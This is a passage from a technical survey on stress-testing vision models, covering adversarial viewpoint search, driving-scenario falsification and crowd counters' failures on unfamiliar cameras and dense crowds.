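Random sampling is enough to find failures when they are common. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found around roads, such as a school bus and a traffic light, and showed them to Google's Inception-v3 classifier. It correctly identified 83% of the objects rendered from ordinary angles, compared with 77% for real ImageNet photographs, so unrealistic rendering was not the main obstacle to recognition. The researchers then rotated and moved each object at random within the camera's view. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of the pictures.

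That figure depends heavily on the distribution of poses they sampled from. Many of the random poses showed vehicles upside down, and most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera. A second experiment is more relevant to a camera that someone has knocked or remounted. The researchers started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one pose parameter at a time. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees, or a 5.4% change in the object's apparent size, was typically enough to cause an error.

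They also compared random search with a simple optimiser, which changed each number slightly, measured how the classifier's output changed and moved in the most promising direction. An attempt succeeded only if the classifier gave one particular wrong label, which is harder to achieve than just any error. Random search succeeded in 78% of attempts and the optimiser in 92%.

AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. The AlexNet figure is weak evidence that models share weaknesses, because AlexNet also got 99.67% of random poses wrong. A more informative result is that YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different dataset, got 75.5% of the Inception-v3 failure poses wrong.

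Retraining on the failures worked only for objects in the training set. Alcorn and colleagues added the misclassified poses to AlexNet's training data, which cut its error rate on random poses of the 30 objects to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same categories, the retrained network was still wrong 89.2% of the time.

### ViewFool and its successors

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to real objects that have no 3D model. The method trains a neural radiance field, or NeRF, on about 100 photographs of an object. This network learns the colour and density at each point in space and can then render the object from new positions. Six numbers describe the viewpoint, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. The researchers limited the range of these numbers so that people could still recognise the object.

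The program searches for a whole distribution of bad viewpoints, p(v), because nobody can place a real camera exactly. It maximises

average classification loss over p(v) + λ × entropy of p(v).

The loss is high when the classifier gives the right label a low probability. Entropy measures how spread out the viewpoints are, and λ determines how much the spread counts. In each of 100 rounds, the program draws 50 viewpoints, renders them and queries the classifier, then adjusts the centre and width of the distribution to favour viewpoints with a high loss.

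Dong and colleagues tried the method on 100 synthetic objects, where they could check the NeRF's pictures against renderings of the original 3D models. The table shows the share of pictures that two classifiers got wrong.

| Viewpoint | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, within the same limits | 54% | 48% |
| Drawn from the optimised distribution | 89% | 82% |
| Centre of that distribution, NeRF picture | 98% | 92% |
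| Centre of that distribution, original model | 91% | 88% |

Some of the failures therefore came from flaws in the NeRF's pictures, but most persisted with the original models. To test the method on real objects, the researchers filmed eight with a handheld phone, keeping the camera near the viewpoint the program had chosen. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of the objects, including a toy school bus and a keyboard. It was right in every frame for the eighth, an orange, perhaps because an orange looks much the same from every side.

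A single optimised distribution tends to settle on one group of bad viewpoints, although an object may have several. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced GMVFool, which searches for several groups at once. With a faster type of NeRF, GMVFool takes about 3 minutes per object, compared with 8 hours for ViewFool.

A comparison of classifiers suggests that deliberate search matters more as models improve. ResNet-50 failed on 64% of random viewpoints and 92% of those found by the search method GMVFool. For Swin-B, a stronger model, the figures were 20% and 70%. A tester who used only random viewpoints would see that Swin-B was better but would miss the large groups of viewpoints on which it still failed.

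Ruan and colleagues also used the failures for training. Their method, VIAT, alternates between finding bad viewpoints and retraining the classifier on them. On new objects from familiar categories, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy at GMVFool's viewpoints from 9% to 60%, compared with 34% for training on random viewpoints. VIAT helped much less on real photographs, raising accuracy from 35.9% to 37.4% on the relevant part of ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles. Most of the improvement may therefore be specific to rendered objects, or to the worst viewpoints, which are uncommon in ObjectNet.

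The two search programs also produced public test sets. ImageNet-V contains 10,000 pictures from viewpoints that ViewFool found. None of the 40 classifiers that Dong and colleagues tried reached 50% accuracy on it, although most scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views. ImageNet-V+ contains about 100,000 pictures from GMVFool. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, an extended version of the GMVFool study, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested larger models that connect pictures with text. The best, a version of BLIP-2, was right on 84% of general views of the synthetic objects and 58% of the ImageNet-V+ pictures. Both groups of pictures show the same kind of rendered object, so the viewpoint probably accounts for most of the difference.

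The ImageNet-V+ dataset uses viewpoints that GMVFool found by searching for failures in one classifier, ViT-B/16. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that many bad viewpoints differ from model to model, so a tester who wants to know another model's weaknesses has to run the search again on that model.

### Failures under familiar conditions

Distribution shift could explain all the failures described so far, since upside-down buses and odd camera angles are rare in training photographs. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) excluded that explanation by training classifiers on about half a million rendered images, with the camera and lights drawn uniformly from fixed ranges, and searching for failures only within those ranges.

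The search starts from an image that the classifier gets right. CMA-ES, a search method that needs only the classifier's output, samples slightly different camera settings and tests them. It then shifts and reshapes the sampling range towards the settings that brought the classifier closest to an error. For ResNet18, a small standard network, a small camera change caused an error for 71% of the starting images. The average change in camera position was 1.83% of the permitted range. Changing the lights instead produced errors in 42% of cases. Three transformers, a newer type of network, were more fragile, with small camera changes causing errors for 85% or 86% of the images.

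These classifiers were not very accurate even on random images. ResNet18 was right on 75% of those showing its training objects and 70% of those showing new ones, so the search was likely to find an error near any correct answer. But Madan and colleagues also ran the search on a much simpler task, sorting lists of random numbers into two groups, with networks that were more than 99% accurate. For most training set sizes, the search still found an error near almost every correct answer. Adding 20,000 of these errors to 100,000 training examples did not help.

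The errors on rendered objects were also scattered across camera positions and directions, with no clear pattern. This is a problem for coverage tests, which rely on failures occurring under conditions a tester can name. If a system is right at one camera position and wrong two centimetres away, both positions may fall under the same level of "camera height", and a test with one image per level could easily miss the failure.

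### The worst of 65,536 random scenes

More recently, Nugent and Deng (2026) compared random testing directly with search in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*. They wrote programs that generate simple scenes from 13 to 69 numbers. For each of three tasks, they trained small networks on random scenes, then recorded the worst error in 65,536 new random scenes and the worst error that a search found. They also ran both tests on MoGe-2, SAM 3 and SAM 3D Body, three large published models that had not trained on these scenes.

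| Task and model | Median error | Worst random scene | Worst found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of a surface, small network | 0.9° | 5.5° | 43° |
| Angle of a surface, MoGe-2 | 22° | 55° | 83° |
| Position of body joints, small network | 16 mm | 114 mm | 510 mm |
| Position of body joints, SAM 3D Body | 68 mm | 841 mm | 1,020 mm |
| Outline of a chair, small network | 0.000006 | 0.004 | 4.5 |
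| Outline of a chair, SAM 3 | 0.002 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The chair scores are an average penalty per pixel, and a model that gave every pixel a 50% chance of being chair would score 0.69. The figures for small networks are averages over five training runs.

Random scenes were enough to expose serious failures in the large models. But the small networks had trained on about five million scenes from the same generator, and testing them on random scenes revealed almost nothing about how bad their errors could be. The deliberate search tried two million scenes per small network, about 30 times as many as the random test, so some of its advantage must come from the larger number of attempts.

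The two results for body joints are compatible because random testing puts an upper bound on how often large errors occur, while the search shows how large a rare error can be. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, a tester who has seen 65,536 random scenes can be 95% confident that fewer than one scene in about 22,000 is worse than the worst one seen. A scene with a 510 mm error can be among those rare scenes.

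Search has no equivalent of the 3/n rule, so a failed search is weak evidence of safety. In the last row of the table, random scenes produced a worse error than a search of one million scenes. The search may have settled in one bad region and missed another. Nugent and Deng also tested each network on the worst scenes found for the others, and this exposed failures that the network's own search had missed. In an early version of their generator, moving an object also changed its colour erratically, so neighbouring scenes could look very different and the optimiser had little to guide it. On the simpler chair task, the networks they had trained to resist such failures had an average worst penalty of 0.17 in their own searches, which rose to 1.66 when scenes from other networks' searches were included. A low worst-case score can therefore mean that the generator is hard to search rather than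 that the model is robust.

### Searching driving scenarios

In a driving test, the tester has to specify how vehicles and people move as well as how they look. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes without fixing every detail. A Scenic program might place a car on the centre line of a lane and another 5 to 8 metres behind it. Each run draws exact positions that fit the description, so one short program defines a distribution over many scenes. Later versions also describe how road users behave once the simulation starts, and *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) combines these descriptions with guided search.

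VerifAI is a toolkit that runs these scenes in a simulator and checks whether the vehicle breaks a stated rule, such as keeping a minimum distance from an obstacle. According to *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), its methods for choosing scenes range from simple random sampling to global optimisation, and it records every violation in a table for later analysis. The guided methods use a score for how close the vehicle came to breaking the rule, so even a safe run helps choose the next scene.

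Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) applied their VERIFAI toolkit to a simulated car that had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to change lanes when they were less than 15 metres away. The search varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. The network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

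The search could find this failure only because the researchers had included the vehicle's colour as a factor. The rule the search checked was also useful, because a network may miss a cone in a few frames without affecting the drive, and a test that scored single images would count those errors the same as the ones that caused the crash.

Dreossi and colleagues also used Scenic to recreate a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a human driver turning left hit a self-driving car. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. The researchers randomly varied the cars' starting positions to study how early a "smart" junction would have to warn of the danger to prevent the collision. Random sampling was suitable because they already knew the type of failure and wanted to learn how it depended on the starting positions and the timing of the warning.

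Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most likely way to fail. It treats a simulation as a series of small disturbances x₁, x₂, …, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian speeding up, each with a stated probability. The search then tries to maximise

p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …

among the series that end in a collision. A program can learn to do this by receiving a reward of log p(x) at each step, which is less negative for more likely disturbances, and a large penalty if the run ends safely. The result depends on the stated probabilities, which may be guesses. It also describes only one route to a collision. Many individually unlikely routes can together be more common, so the method doesn't measure the total risk.

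### Whether anyone will encounter these failures

Search may find cases that nobody will ever encounter, so its results don't estimate error rates in use. A score of 58% on ImageNet-V+ doesn't mean that BLIP-2 will be wrong 42% of the time in a shop or a station, and recognizing an upside-down bus is a low priority for most buyers. Testers need to check that each scene they find is physically possible, that a person could give the right answer, and that an error would matter.

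A failure that is rare per image may still occur often in service. A camera that analyses one image per second processes 86,400 a day. A failure that occurs in 1 in 100,000 images would affect nearly one image a day on average, but a test of 10,000 random images would probably miss it. The failures would come in runs because neighbouring frames are alike, and a run is more likely than a single failure to leave a person undetected for long enough to matter.

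The phone videos from the ViewFool study also show that some bad viewpoints are easy to reach. The researchers held the camera only roughly in place, and ResNet-50 still failed in most frames for seven objects. People with a reason to avoid detection, such as those carrying a concealed weapon, may look for the system's weaknesses, so how often ordinary visitors adopt a pose is a poor guide to how often these people will use it.

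The objection is weakest for a fixed camera, where an unusual viewpoint affects every image, as it did for the Stretch robot. In the five-factor example, a tester who knows the camera's height and tilt can hold both fixed and sample only crowd density, light and weather at random. That leaves 1,000 combinations, so 10,000 random images include each one about ten times. If the camera is low, the failure in packed crowds at dusk affects one image in 100 instead of one in 1,000, so the tester sees about 100 examples.

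## Crowd counters and person detectors on unfamiliar scenes

Most of the published evidence on crowd counters comes from cross-dataset tests, in which researchers train a model on one collection of images and test it on another without further training. Camera height, crowd density, image quality and background all change at once, as they do when a buyer connects a counter to a new camera, so researchers can measure the total loss of accuracy but can't tell what caused it. Rendered crowds help to separate the causes because a tester can vary density and light around one fixed camera, which would otherwise take months of footage from the site.

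### Why a counter depends on its training cameras

A density-map counter learns which number belongs with which local pattern of pixels, and that number depends on the camera as well as the crowd. Suppose a camera pointing straight down records k pixels per metre of ground, and the crowd density is ρ people per square metre. A square of 8 × 8 pixels then contains, on average,

64ρ/k²

people. At 4 people per square metre, this is 0.10 with 50 pixels per metre and 0.41 with 25. Raising the camera to twice its height therefore quadruples the value that the network has to produce for the same crowd. Packing four times as many people into the same space would do the same. A counter trained on low cameras and sparse crowds has met only small values, and has to guess at the larger ones from patterns it has never seen, with smaller heads that partly hide one another.

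The training labels make this worse. Many researchers give every head a blob of the same size, however large the head appears. On a nearby head, the blob covers only the middle, so the edge of the head is labeled zero, like the background. In a distant crowd, the blobs spread over the heads and the gaps between them. Peng and Chan call this label ambiguity. The network can learn a pattern for the edges of heads at one distance that is wrong at another.

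*L2HCount* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tries to make dense training pictures from sparse ones, because dense crowds are laborious to label. It shifts a photograph slightly to each side and blends the two copies, which doubles the number of heads. The blend is unrealistic where heads overlap, because both stay half visible, whereas a real person hides whoever is behind. Doubling may also be too small a change, since crowded test collections can have four times as many people per picture as sparse ones.

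### Errors on an unseen collection

The most common cross-dataset test uses the two parts of ShanghaiTech. Part A has 482 crowded photos from the web, with an average of 501 people in each, and Part B has 716 photos of streets in Shanghai, with an average of 123. Another dataset, UCF-QNRF, has about 1,500 photos, each showing between 49 and 12,865 people.

The table gives the mean absolute error in people per picture. Results in the same column are for the same test pictures, so the difference between a counter trained on that part and one trained elsewhere shows how much unfamiliar scenes increase the error. MCNN, SFCN and MAN are plain counters. *Domain-General Crowd Counting in Unseen Scenarios* (Du, Deng and Shi, 2022) introduced DCCUS, the first counter designed to work on unseen collections. MPCount is Peng and Chan's method, and GBDGC comes from *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent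 Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* (Chen, Xia and Wang, 2026). The results for counters trained and tested on the same part are from *Pixel-wise Crowd Understanding via Synthetic Data* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2020).

| Counter | Trained on | Error on Part A | Error on Part B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCNN (2016) | Same part | 110.2 | 26.4 |
| MCNN (2016) | Other part | 221.4 | 85.2 |
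| SFCN (2019) | Same part | 64.8 | 7.6 |
| MAN (2022) | Other part | 133.6 | 22.1 |
| DCCUS (2022) | Other part | 121.8 | 12.6 |
| MPCount (2024) | Other part | 99.6 | 11.4 |
| GBDGC (2026) | Other part | 97.5 | 11.1 |
| MAN (2022) | UCF-QNRF | 67.1 | 12.5 |
| GBDGC (2026) | UCF-QNRF | 64.1 | 13.0 |

MCNN's error doubled on Part A and tripled on Part B when it was trained on pictures from the other part. GBDGC, the best of these methods when trained on the other part, still has an error almost 50% higher than SFCN's on both parts. The remaining gap is probably larger, because SFCN dates from 2019 and newer counters do better on the collections they were trained on.

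Progress has also slowed. For counters trained on Part B and tested on Part A, the error fell from 121.8 to 99.6 between 2022 and 2024, but it has fallen by only about 2% since. The other 2025 and 2026 methods that Chen and colleagues list have errors between 98.5 and 104.9.

The choice of training pictures made more difference than these methods did. MAN isn't specially designed for unfamiliar scenes, but its error on Part A was half as large when it was trained on UCF-QNRF instead of Part B. When both were trained on UCF-QNRF, GBDGC was slightly better than MAN on Part A and slightly worse on Part B. UCF-QNRF has more pictures than either part of ShanghaiTech and a much wider range of crowds, so the results don't show whether quantity or variety helped more. Either way, a buyer may learn more by asking a supplier about its training pictures than about its method.

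### How DCCUS and MPCount work

DCCUS makes use of the differences within a single collection. The program sorts the training pictures into a few groups with similar features. At each step it sets aside a picture from one group, updates a trial copy of the network on pictures from the others, and tests the copy on the picture it set aside. If θ stands for the network's parameters and θ′ for those of the trial copy, the real update is

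θ ← θ − γ[∇L_train(θ) + ∇L_held-out(θ′)],

where L is the counting error plus some additional penalties, ∇ is its gradient and γ is the step size. The second term favours changes that also help with a group left out of the trial update. A separate branch of the network learns what is peculiar to each group, such as its buildings, and the counter drops this branch after training.

Starting from the same basic network, the full method reduced the error from 22.0 to 12.6 on Part B and from 164.9 to 121.8 on Part A. But using five groups instead of four raised the error on Part B from 12.6 to 16.5. A buyer without labelled pictures from the new site could not tell which number of groups works best there.

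MPCount instead makes a second version of each training picture with different colour and sharpness, and discards features that change too much between the two. Another part of the network predicts whether each patch of 16 × 16 pixels contains any heads, and the counter deletes its estimate in patches predicted to be empty. Adding this check to the basic network lowered the error on Part B from 21.6 to 14.4, compared with 11.4 for the full method, so much of the original error may have come from counting people in empty background. Neither method changes the camera's height or tilt in its training pictures, so neither directly prepares the network for a new viewpoint.

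A method designed to generalise can also do worse than a plain one. Peng and Chan trained several counters only on pictures of stadiums and tested them on streets. DCCUS, which is designed to generalise, had an error of 90, compared with 42 and 45 for two plain counters and 37 for MPCount. Peng and Chan suggest that pictures of a single type of scene are too alike to sort into meaningful groups. This matters for an operator who trains a counter on footage from one venue and then uses it at another. Training on streets and testing on stadiums was harder, and even MPCount had an error of 219.

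Peng and Chan ran a similar test with snow and fog. MPCount's error was 31 when it was trained on snow and tested on fog, and 216 when it was trained on fog and tested on snow. They did not match the two sets for crowd size, which could account for much of the difference, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of weather.

### The crowds of Grand Theft Auto V

Rendered crowds can be far more varied than any labelled collection of photographs. In *Learning from Synthetic Data for Crowd Counting in the Wild*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019) rendered crowds with the computer game Grand Theft Auto V, whose makers allow players to modify it for non-commercial use. The resulting GCC dataset has 15,212 pictures and 7.6 million labelled people, with up to 3,995 in one picture.

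The researchers chose 100 places in the game's fictional city, including beaches, shops and a stadium, and set up four cameras in each, at different heights and angles. They marked the area where people could plausibly stand. For every picture, their program picked a time of day, one of seven kinds of weather, and the number and positions of the people. Daytime and fine weather were more common than darkness and storms. The people were based on 265 character models, each with six variations in clothing and hair.

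The game can't show more than 256 people at once, so the program built larger crowds in stages. It filled one strip of ground, saved the image and the head positions, emptied the strip and filled the next, then merged the images. Finally, it deleted the labels of heads hidden behind other people or objects. A counter with a perfect score on GCC would therefore undercount the people present when a low camera films a dense crowd.

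Each place has four cameras, so the researchers could test the effect of a new camera separately from that of a new place. They split the pictures in three different ways, each time training SFCN on three-quarters of them and testing it on the rest.

| Test pictures | Mean absolute error | Overlap between predicted and true crowd areas |
|---|---|---|
| Random quarter of all pictures | 36.2 | 84.5% |
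| One unfamiliar camera at each place | 56.0 | 84.1% |
| 25 unfamiliar places | 89.3 | 84.3% |

An unfamiliar camera raised the error by 55%, even though the counter had trained on the same place from three other positions. At unfamiliar places, the error was two and a half times as high as in the random test. The last column shows the accuracy, measured as average overlap for crowd and background, of a version of the network that only marks which parts of the picture contain a crowd. That accuracy hardly changed. Networks of this type can still find the crowd in a new scene while misjudging how many people are in it. An operator who checks a counter by seeing whether the coloured overlay covers the right area would miss this error.

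The random test also shows how a supplier's own figures can mislead. If the developer splits pictures at random, frames from the same camera end up in both the training and test sets, and the error looks much smaller than it will be at a customer's site.

### From the game to real crowds

A counter trained only on GCC's rendered pictures does much worse on real photographs than one trained on photographs. Wang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with CycleGAN, which translates pictures from one style to another without needing matching pairs. One network makes a rendered picture look like a photograph, and a second converts it back. A third is trained to distinguish the translated pictures from real photographs, which pushes the first to make its translations more realistic. Training also penalises any difference between the original picture and the version converted back.

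Ordinary CycleGAN tended to smear the fine texture of heads in crowds, so the researchers added a penalty based on structural similarity, which compares local averages, contrast and patterns. They called the result SE CycleGAN. In their 2020 paper, they also trained the translator and the counter together.

| Training pictures | Part A | Part B | UCF-QNRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC as rendered | 160.0 | 22.8 | 275.5 |
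| GCC after CycleGAN | 143.3 | 25.4 | 257.3 |
| GCC after SE CycleGAN | 123.4 | 19.9 | 230.4 |
| SE CycleGAN and counter trained together | 119.6 | 16.4 | 225.9 |
| Labelled photographs from the same collection | 64.8 | 7.6 | 102.0 |

The last row is for a larger version of SFCN that had also been trained on GCC, so it slightly exaggerates the advantage of real photographs. Still, the error with the best translation method was about twice that row's error on all three collections. MAN had an error of 22.1 on Part B after training on the real but much more crowded photographs of Part A, and training on untranslated game pictures worked about as well. Translation also needs unlabelled photographs from the new site, which the counters in the cross-dataset table did not have.

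Two further steps contributed to these results, one of which was removing game pictures that didn't resemble the target collection. For Part B, this left only pictures with 10 to 600 people, taken between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m., without rain, fog or thunder. Without the two steps, translation raised the error on Part A from 163.6 to 180.1 with CycleGAN and 169.8 with SE CycleGAN. An operator usually knows a site's opening hours and rough capacity, so selecting pictures this way should be practical.

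The second step is riskier. The counter sometimes produced absurdly high values on background objects absent from the game. The researchers set a ceiling at the highest density in the synthetic data, and the program replaced any estimate above it with zero. This removes false crowds from walls and trees. But if part of a real crowd were denser than anything in the game, the program would leave those people out of the count, where the danger was greatest. Replacing those estimates with the ceiling value instead of zero would reduce this undercount.

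GCC is more useful as preparation for training on real photographs. Counters trained first on GCC and then on collections of labelled photographs had errors on those collections that were on average 15% lower than with the usual starting points. Training on GCC first also helped on unseen collections. For an SFCN trained on UCF-QNRF, it reduced the error from 17.2 to 14.2 on Part B and from 108.0 to 101.4 on Part A.

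The density of the rendered crowds mattered even when the game pictures were used only as preparation. With 1,800 pictures from the sparsest scenes, the later error on UCF-QNRF was 131.4, compared with 115.0 for the same number from the most crowded scenes. Lighting also made a difference, with an error of 117.2 after 2,500 daytime pictures and 126.7 after 2,500 darker ones. The program chose the time of day at random, so crowd sizes were probably similar in the two groups. The darker pictures likely led to a higher error because UCF-QNRF contains few dark photographs. The experiment doesn't show how well either counter would work at night.

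### One factor at a time in CrowdX

GCC varies many things together, but CrowdX, the synthetic crowds of Hou and colleagues described earlier, allows a more direct comparison of causes. In each row below, the test pictures stay the same and only the training pictures change.

| Test pictures | Error after training on the same kind | Error after training on the opposite kind |
|---|---|---|
| Camera 30° downward | 20.1 | 179.5 (straight down) |
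| Camera straight down | 12.8 | 65.3 (30°) |
| More than 400 people | 33.2 | 154.8 (fewer than 200) |
| Fewer than 200 people | 9.4 | 27.8 (more than 400) |
| City background | 14.9 | 61.2 (plain colour) |
| Plain-coloured background | 11.6 | 33.3 (city) |
| Low resolution | 15.1 | 32.7 (high) |
| High resolution | 19.8 | 18.3 (low) |

Changes in camera angle and crowd size did the most harm, although the ranking depends on how large a change the researchers chose for each factor. A camera that sagged by 5 degrees would matter less than this 60-degree change. In most rows, going from an easy view to a hard one does far more harm than the reverse. A supplier that has filmed only from directly overhead therefore has more reason to worry about a shallow street camera than a supplier with only shallow street footage has to worry about an overhead one.

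Hou and colleagues found that a counter trained on 512 × 384 pixel images did slightly better on 1024 × 768 images than one trained at that size, while a counter trained on the larger images had twice the error on the smaller ones. They ran this comparison only with plain backgrounds and the camera at 30 degrees. Many installations reduce resolution when the network connection is slow, so testers should also try the lower setting.

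Hou and colleagues conclude that counters are more accurate with fewer people. The counters do miscount fewer people in smaller crowds, but their percentage error is probably not lower. An error of 9.4 people is about 9% of a crowd of 100, the middle of the first range, while an error of 33.2 people is about 5% of a crowd of 700.

A counter trained on crowds of all sizes had lower errors in every size range than counters trained on that range alone. Its errors were 8.8 with fewer than 200 people, 14.3 with 200 to 400, and 23.2 with more than 400. Similarly, a counter trained at both 30 and 50 degrees did better at each angle than one trained at that angle alone, and had an error of only 11.7 at 70 degrees, an angle absent from its training data. The mixed training sets also contained more pictures, which may explain some of the improvement.

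Camera angle also affected accuracy on real photographs. On the street pictures of ShanghaiTech Part B, counters trained on CrowdX at 30 or 50 degrees had an error of about 39, compared with 57 for 70 degrees and 68 for straight-down views. On the same pictures, training on rendered cities gave a higher error (37.8) than training on people in front of plain colours (33.7). Hou and colleagues think that complex backgrounds interfere with what the network learns about people.

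### Pedestrian detectors and groups of cameras

Person detectors can also overfit to the dataset they were trained on. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2021) trained detectors on one set of street pictures and tested them on others. Specialised pedestrian detectors that did very well on their own dataset did poorly on unfamiliar streets, where a general-purpose object detector with no adjustments for pedestrians did much better. The researchers attribute this to designers tuning details such as expected box shapes to popular benchmarks, and to training on driving videos with too few pedestrians and too little variety. Training first on dense, varied pictures from the web improved the results, much as training on UCF-QNRF helped crowd counters.

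Several cameras around the same square can reduce occlusion, because a person hidden from one may be visible to another. A common type of multi-camera detector projects each camera's features onto a shared map of the ground, then looks for places where they agree that someone is standing. The projection depends on knowing each camera's position and direction. If a camera at height c has slipped by a small angle δ from its recorded tilt, a person at distance d appears on the map in the wrong place by about

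δ(c² + d²)/c,

with δ in radians. For someone 15 m away, an error of one degree amounts to 0.6 m with a camera at 8 m, and 1.4 m with a camera at 3 m. In a crowd with people half a metre apart, the low camera would then place each person nearly three places away from where the other cameras put them.

Measuring a camera's new position corrects the map, but the network may still have learned the old arrangement. In *Bringing Generalization to Deep Multi-View Pedestrian Detection*, Vora, Dutta and colleagues (2021) separately tested detectors with a different number of cameras, different camera positions and a new scene. They found that the leading detectors had overfitted to a single scene and camera layout. Some designs stack the features from each camera in a fixed order, so they must be retrained to work with more or fewer cameras. The researchers' own model averages the features instead,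 so it works with any number of cameras, but it will still miss anyone visible only to a camera that has failed.

### Average error and the most crowded pictures

For safety, the pictures that matter most are usually the few with the densest crowds, and mean absolute error gives them no special weight. If a counter misses 15,000 people in one picture out of 1,500, that adds only 10 to its mean absolute error. Researchers therefore often also report the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. That one picture would produce a root mean squared error of 387 even if every other count were exact.

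Two models with nearly equal mean absolute errors can differ more in root mean squared error. Chen and colleagues trained GBDGC and DCCUS on ShanghaiTech Part B and compared them on NWPU-Crowd, whose images contain up to 20,033 people each. The mean absolute errors were 173 and 175, but the root mean squared error was 599 for GBDGC and 689 for DCCUS. GBDGC probably made fewer very large errors, which a buyer comparing only mean absolute errors would not notice.

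Neither measure shows whether a counter reports too many people or too few. AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues (2026), in *HAJJv2-CrowdCount*, provide some of the clearest evidence on this. They counted the people in 167 frames from nine videos of the Hajj pilgrimage to Mecca, many of them filmed from steep angles. Then they tested three recent counters that had not trained on such footage:

- YOLO-World is a detector that draws a box around anything matching a written description, in this case a person.
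- SAM3Count uses SAM 3, a large general-purpose model, to outline each person, then counts the outlines.
- APGCC marks the centre of each head with a point. It had trained on the ShanghaiTech photographs.

| People in the frame | SAM3Count error | YOLO-World error | APGCC error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 16.4 | 30.3 | 135.8 |
| 100 to 300 | 62.1 | 100.2 | 184.3 |
| 300 to 1,000 | 308.1 | 304.8 | 114.9 |
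| All of the above | 70.4 | 92.0 | 152.9 |
| About 1,700 (one video) | 1,698 | 1,699 | 392 |

SAM3Count had the best average and would rank first in most comparisons, but it found almost nobody in the video with about 1,700 people. It merged neighbouring pilgrims, many in near-identical white garments, into a single outline, while YOLO-World failed on people whose bodies were mostly hidden. Over the eight less crowded videos, SAM3Count counted 54% of the people and YOLO-World 28%.

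The averages in the table imply that only about 18 of the 148 frames in the main test had more than 300 people, yet these frames account for more than half of SAM3Count's average error. With half as many such frames, its average error would have been considerably lower, but the counter would have been just as unsafe. Eighteen frames are also a small sample, and because they were taken one second apart, nearly all of them could show the same crowd.

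APGCC's result for these frames should also be interpreted cautiously, because it reported more than twice the true number of people overall, and a program that guesses high will look good when the crowd is large. If most of the 18 frames had just over 300 people, as the other counters' errors suggest, always answering 320 would have done better. But APGCC does respond to crowd size, since it reported roughly 1,300 people in the most crowded video.

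The labels also affect the comparison, because the annotators counted only people they could see clearly and left out those who were heavily hidden. The true crowds were therefore larger than the labelled counts, so SAM3Count and YOLO-World undercounted by more than the table suggests, and some of APGCC's extra heads may have belonged to real people. For three videos, annotators also started from a detector's output and added the people it had missed, which could favour counters that make similar mistakes to that detector.

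These results only partly show whether counters overcount or undercount. Counters that must separate each body with a box or outline undercount dense crowds. Counters that mark heads can err in either direction. APGCC, for example, overcounted in ordinary scenes but undercounted in the most crowded one. The cross-dataset tests of density-map counters give the size of the error but not its direction.

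Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the two approaches in *Count Anything*. Their model, also built on SAM 3, has one branch that finds whole objects and another that marks points on a fine grid. It then merges the results and removes duplicates. The first branch has a limited number of candidate regions, which may be too few for a packed scene. The second has far more candidates and suits small, crowded objects. Lei and colleagues report much better accuracy than earlier counters that accept written descriptions, across six fields that include microscopy, farming and satellite images. An average over such different subjects is weak evidence of accuracy at a packed station entrance, so a buyer would still need to know the model's error there, broken down by crowd size.

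Choosing the best of the three Hajj counters for each frame would lower the average error from 70.4 to 44.1, but that requires knowing how dense the crowd is. SAM3Count's own count can't provide this because it tended to fall as the crowd grew (its correlation with the true count was −0.89). A density alert of the kind tried in France in 2024 would have the same problem if it relied on such a counter. With the threshold set at 300 people, the count on the operator's screen would be falling as the crowd passed 300, and the alert would not go off.

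## Domain randomisation and the match between simulated and real failures

Crowd counters trained only on video-game images made much larger errors on real photographs than counters trained on photographs. This is an example of the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between results in simulation and results with real cameras in real places. Developers can try to narrow the gap with more lifelike rendering. Domain randomisation instead relies on randomly varied scenes, some of which look nothing like the real world. Testers who use it to look for failures need to know whether the failures they find in simulation would also occur with a real camera.

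### From parameters to pictures

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose which properties of the scene to vary, such as camera height, lighting, textures and the number of people.
2. Choose a range for each, and how often each value should occur.
3. Draw one value of each at random.
4. Render the picture and save the right answer with it.
5. Train the model on the picture, or run a finished model on it and score the result. Then go back to step 3.

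Most of the difficulty lies in the first two steps. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), recommends starting with a few essential parameters, because the time needed to evaluate a system grows exponentially with their number. Including a visible parameter, such as the size of an object, also helps the developer check that the simulator is using the values it samples.

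Most developers randomise a simulation's settings once, at the start of each run. Changing them at every moment can produce impossible scenes. If the cubes in a stack kept changing size without moving, for example, they would overlap or leave gaps. Similarly, a tester simulating video from a street camera would choose the camera height and everyone's clothing at random once per clip.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) includes a short formula for the training version. Let x stand for the properties that determine the right answer y, and e for the irrelevant ones. If o(x, e) is the resulting picture and g is the network, training minimises

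the average, over random x and e, of loss(g(o(x, e)), y).

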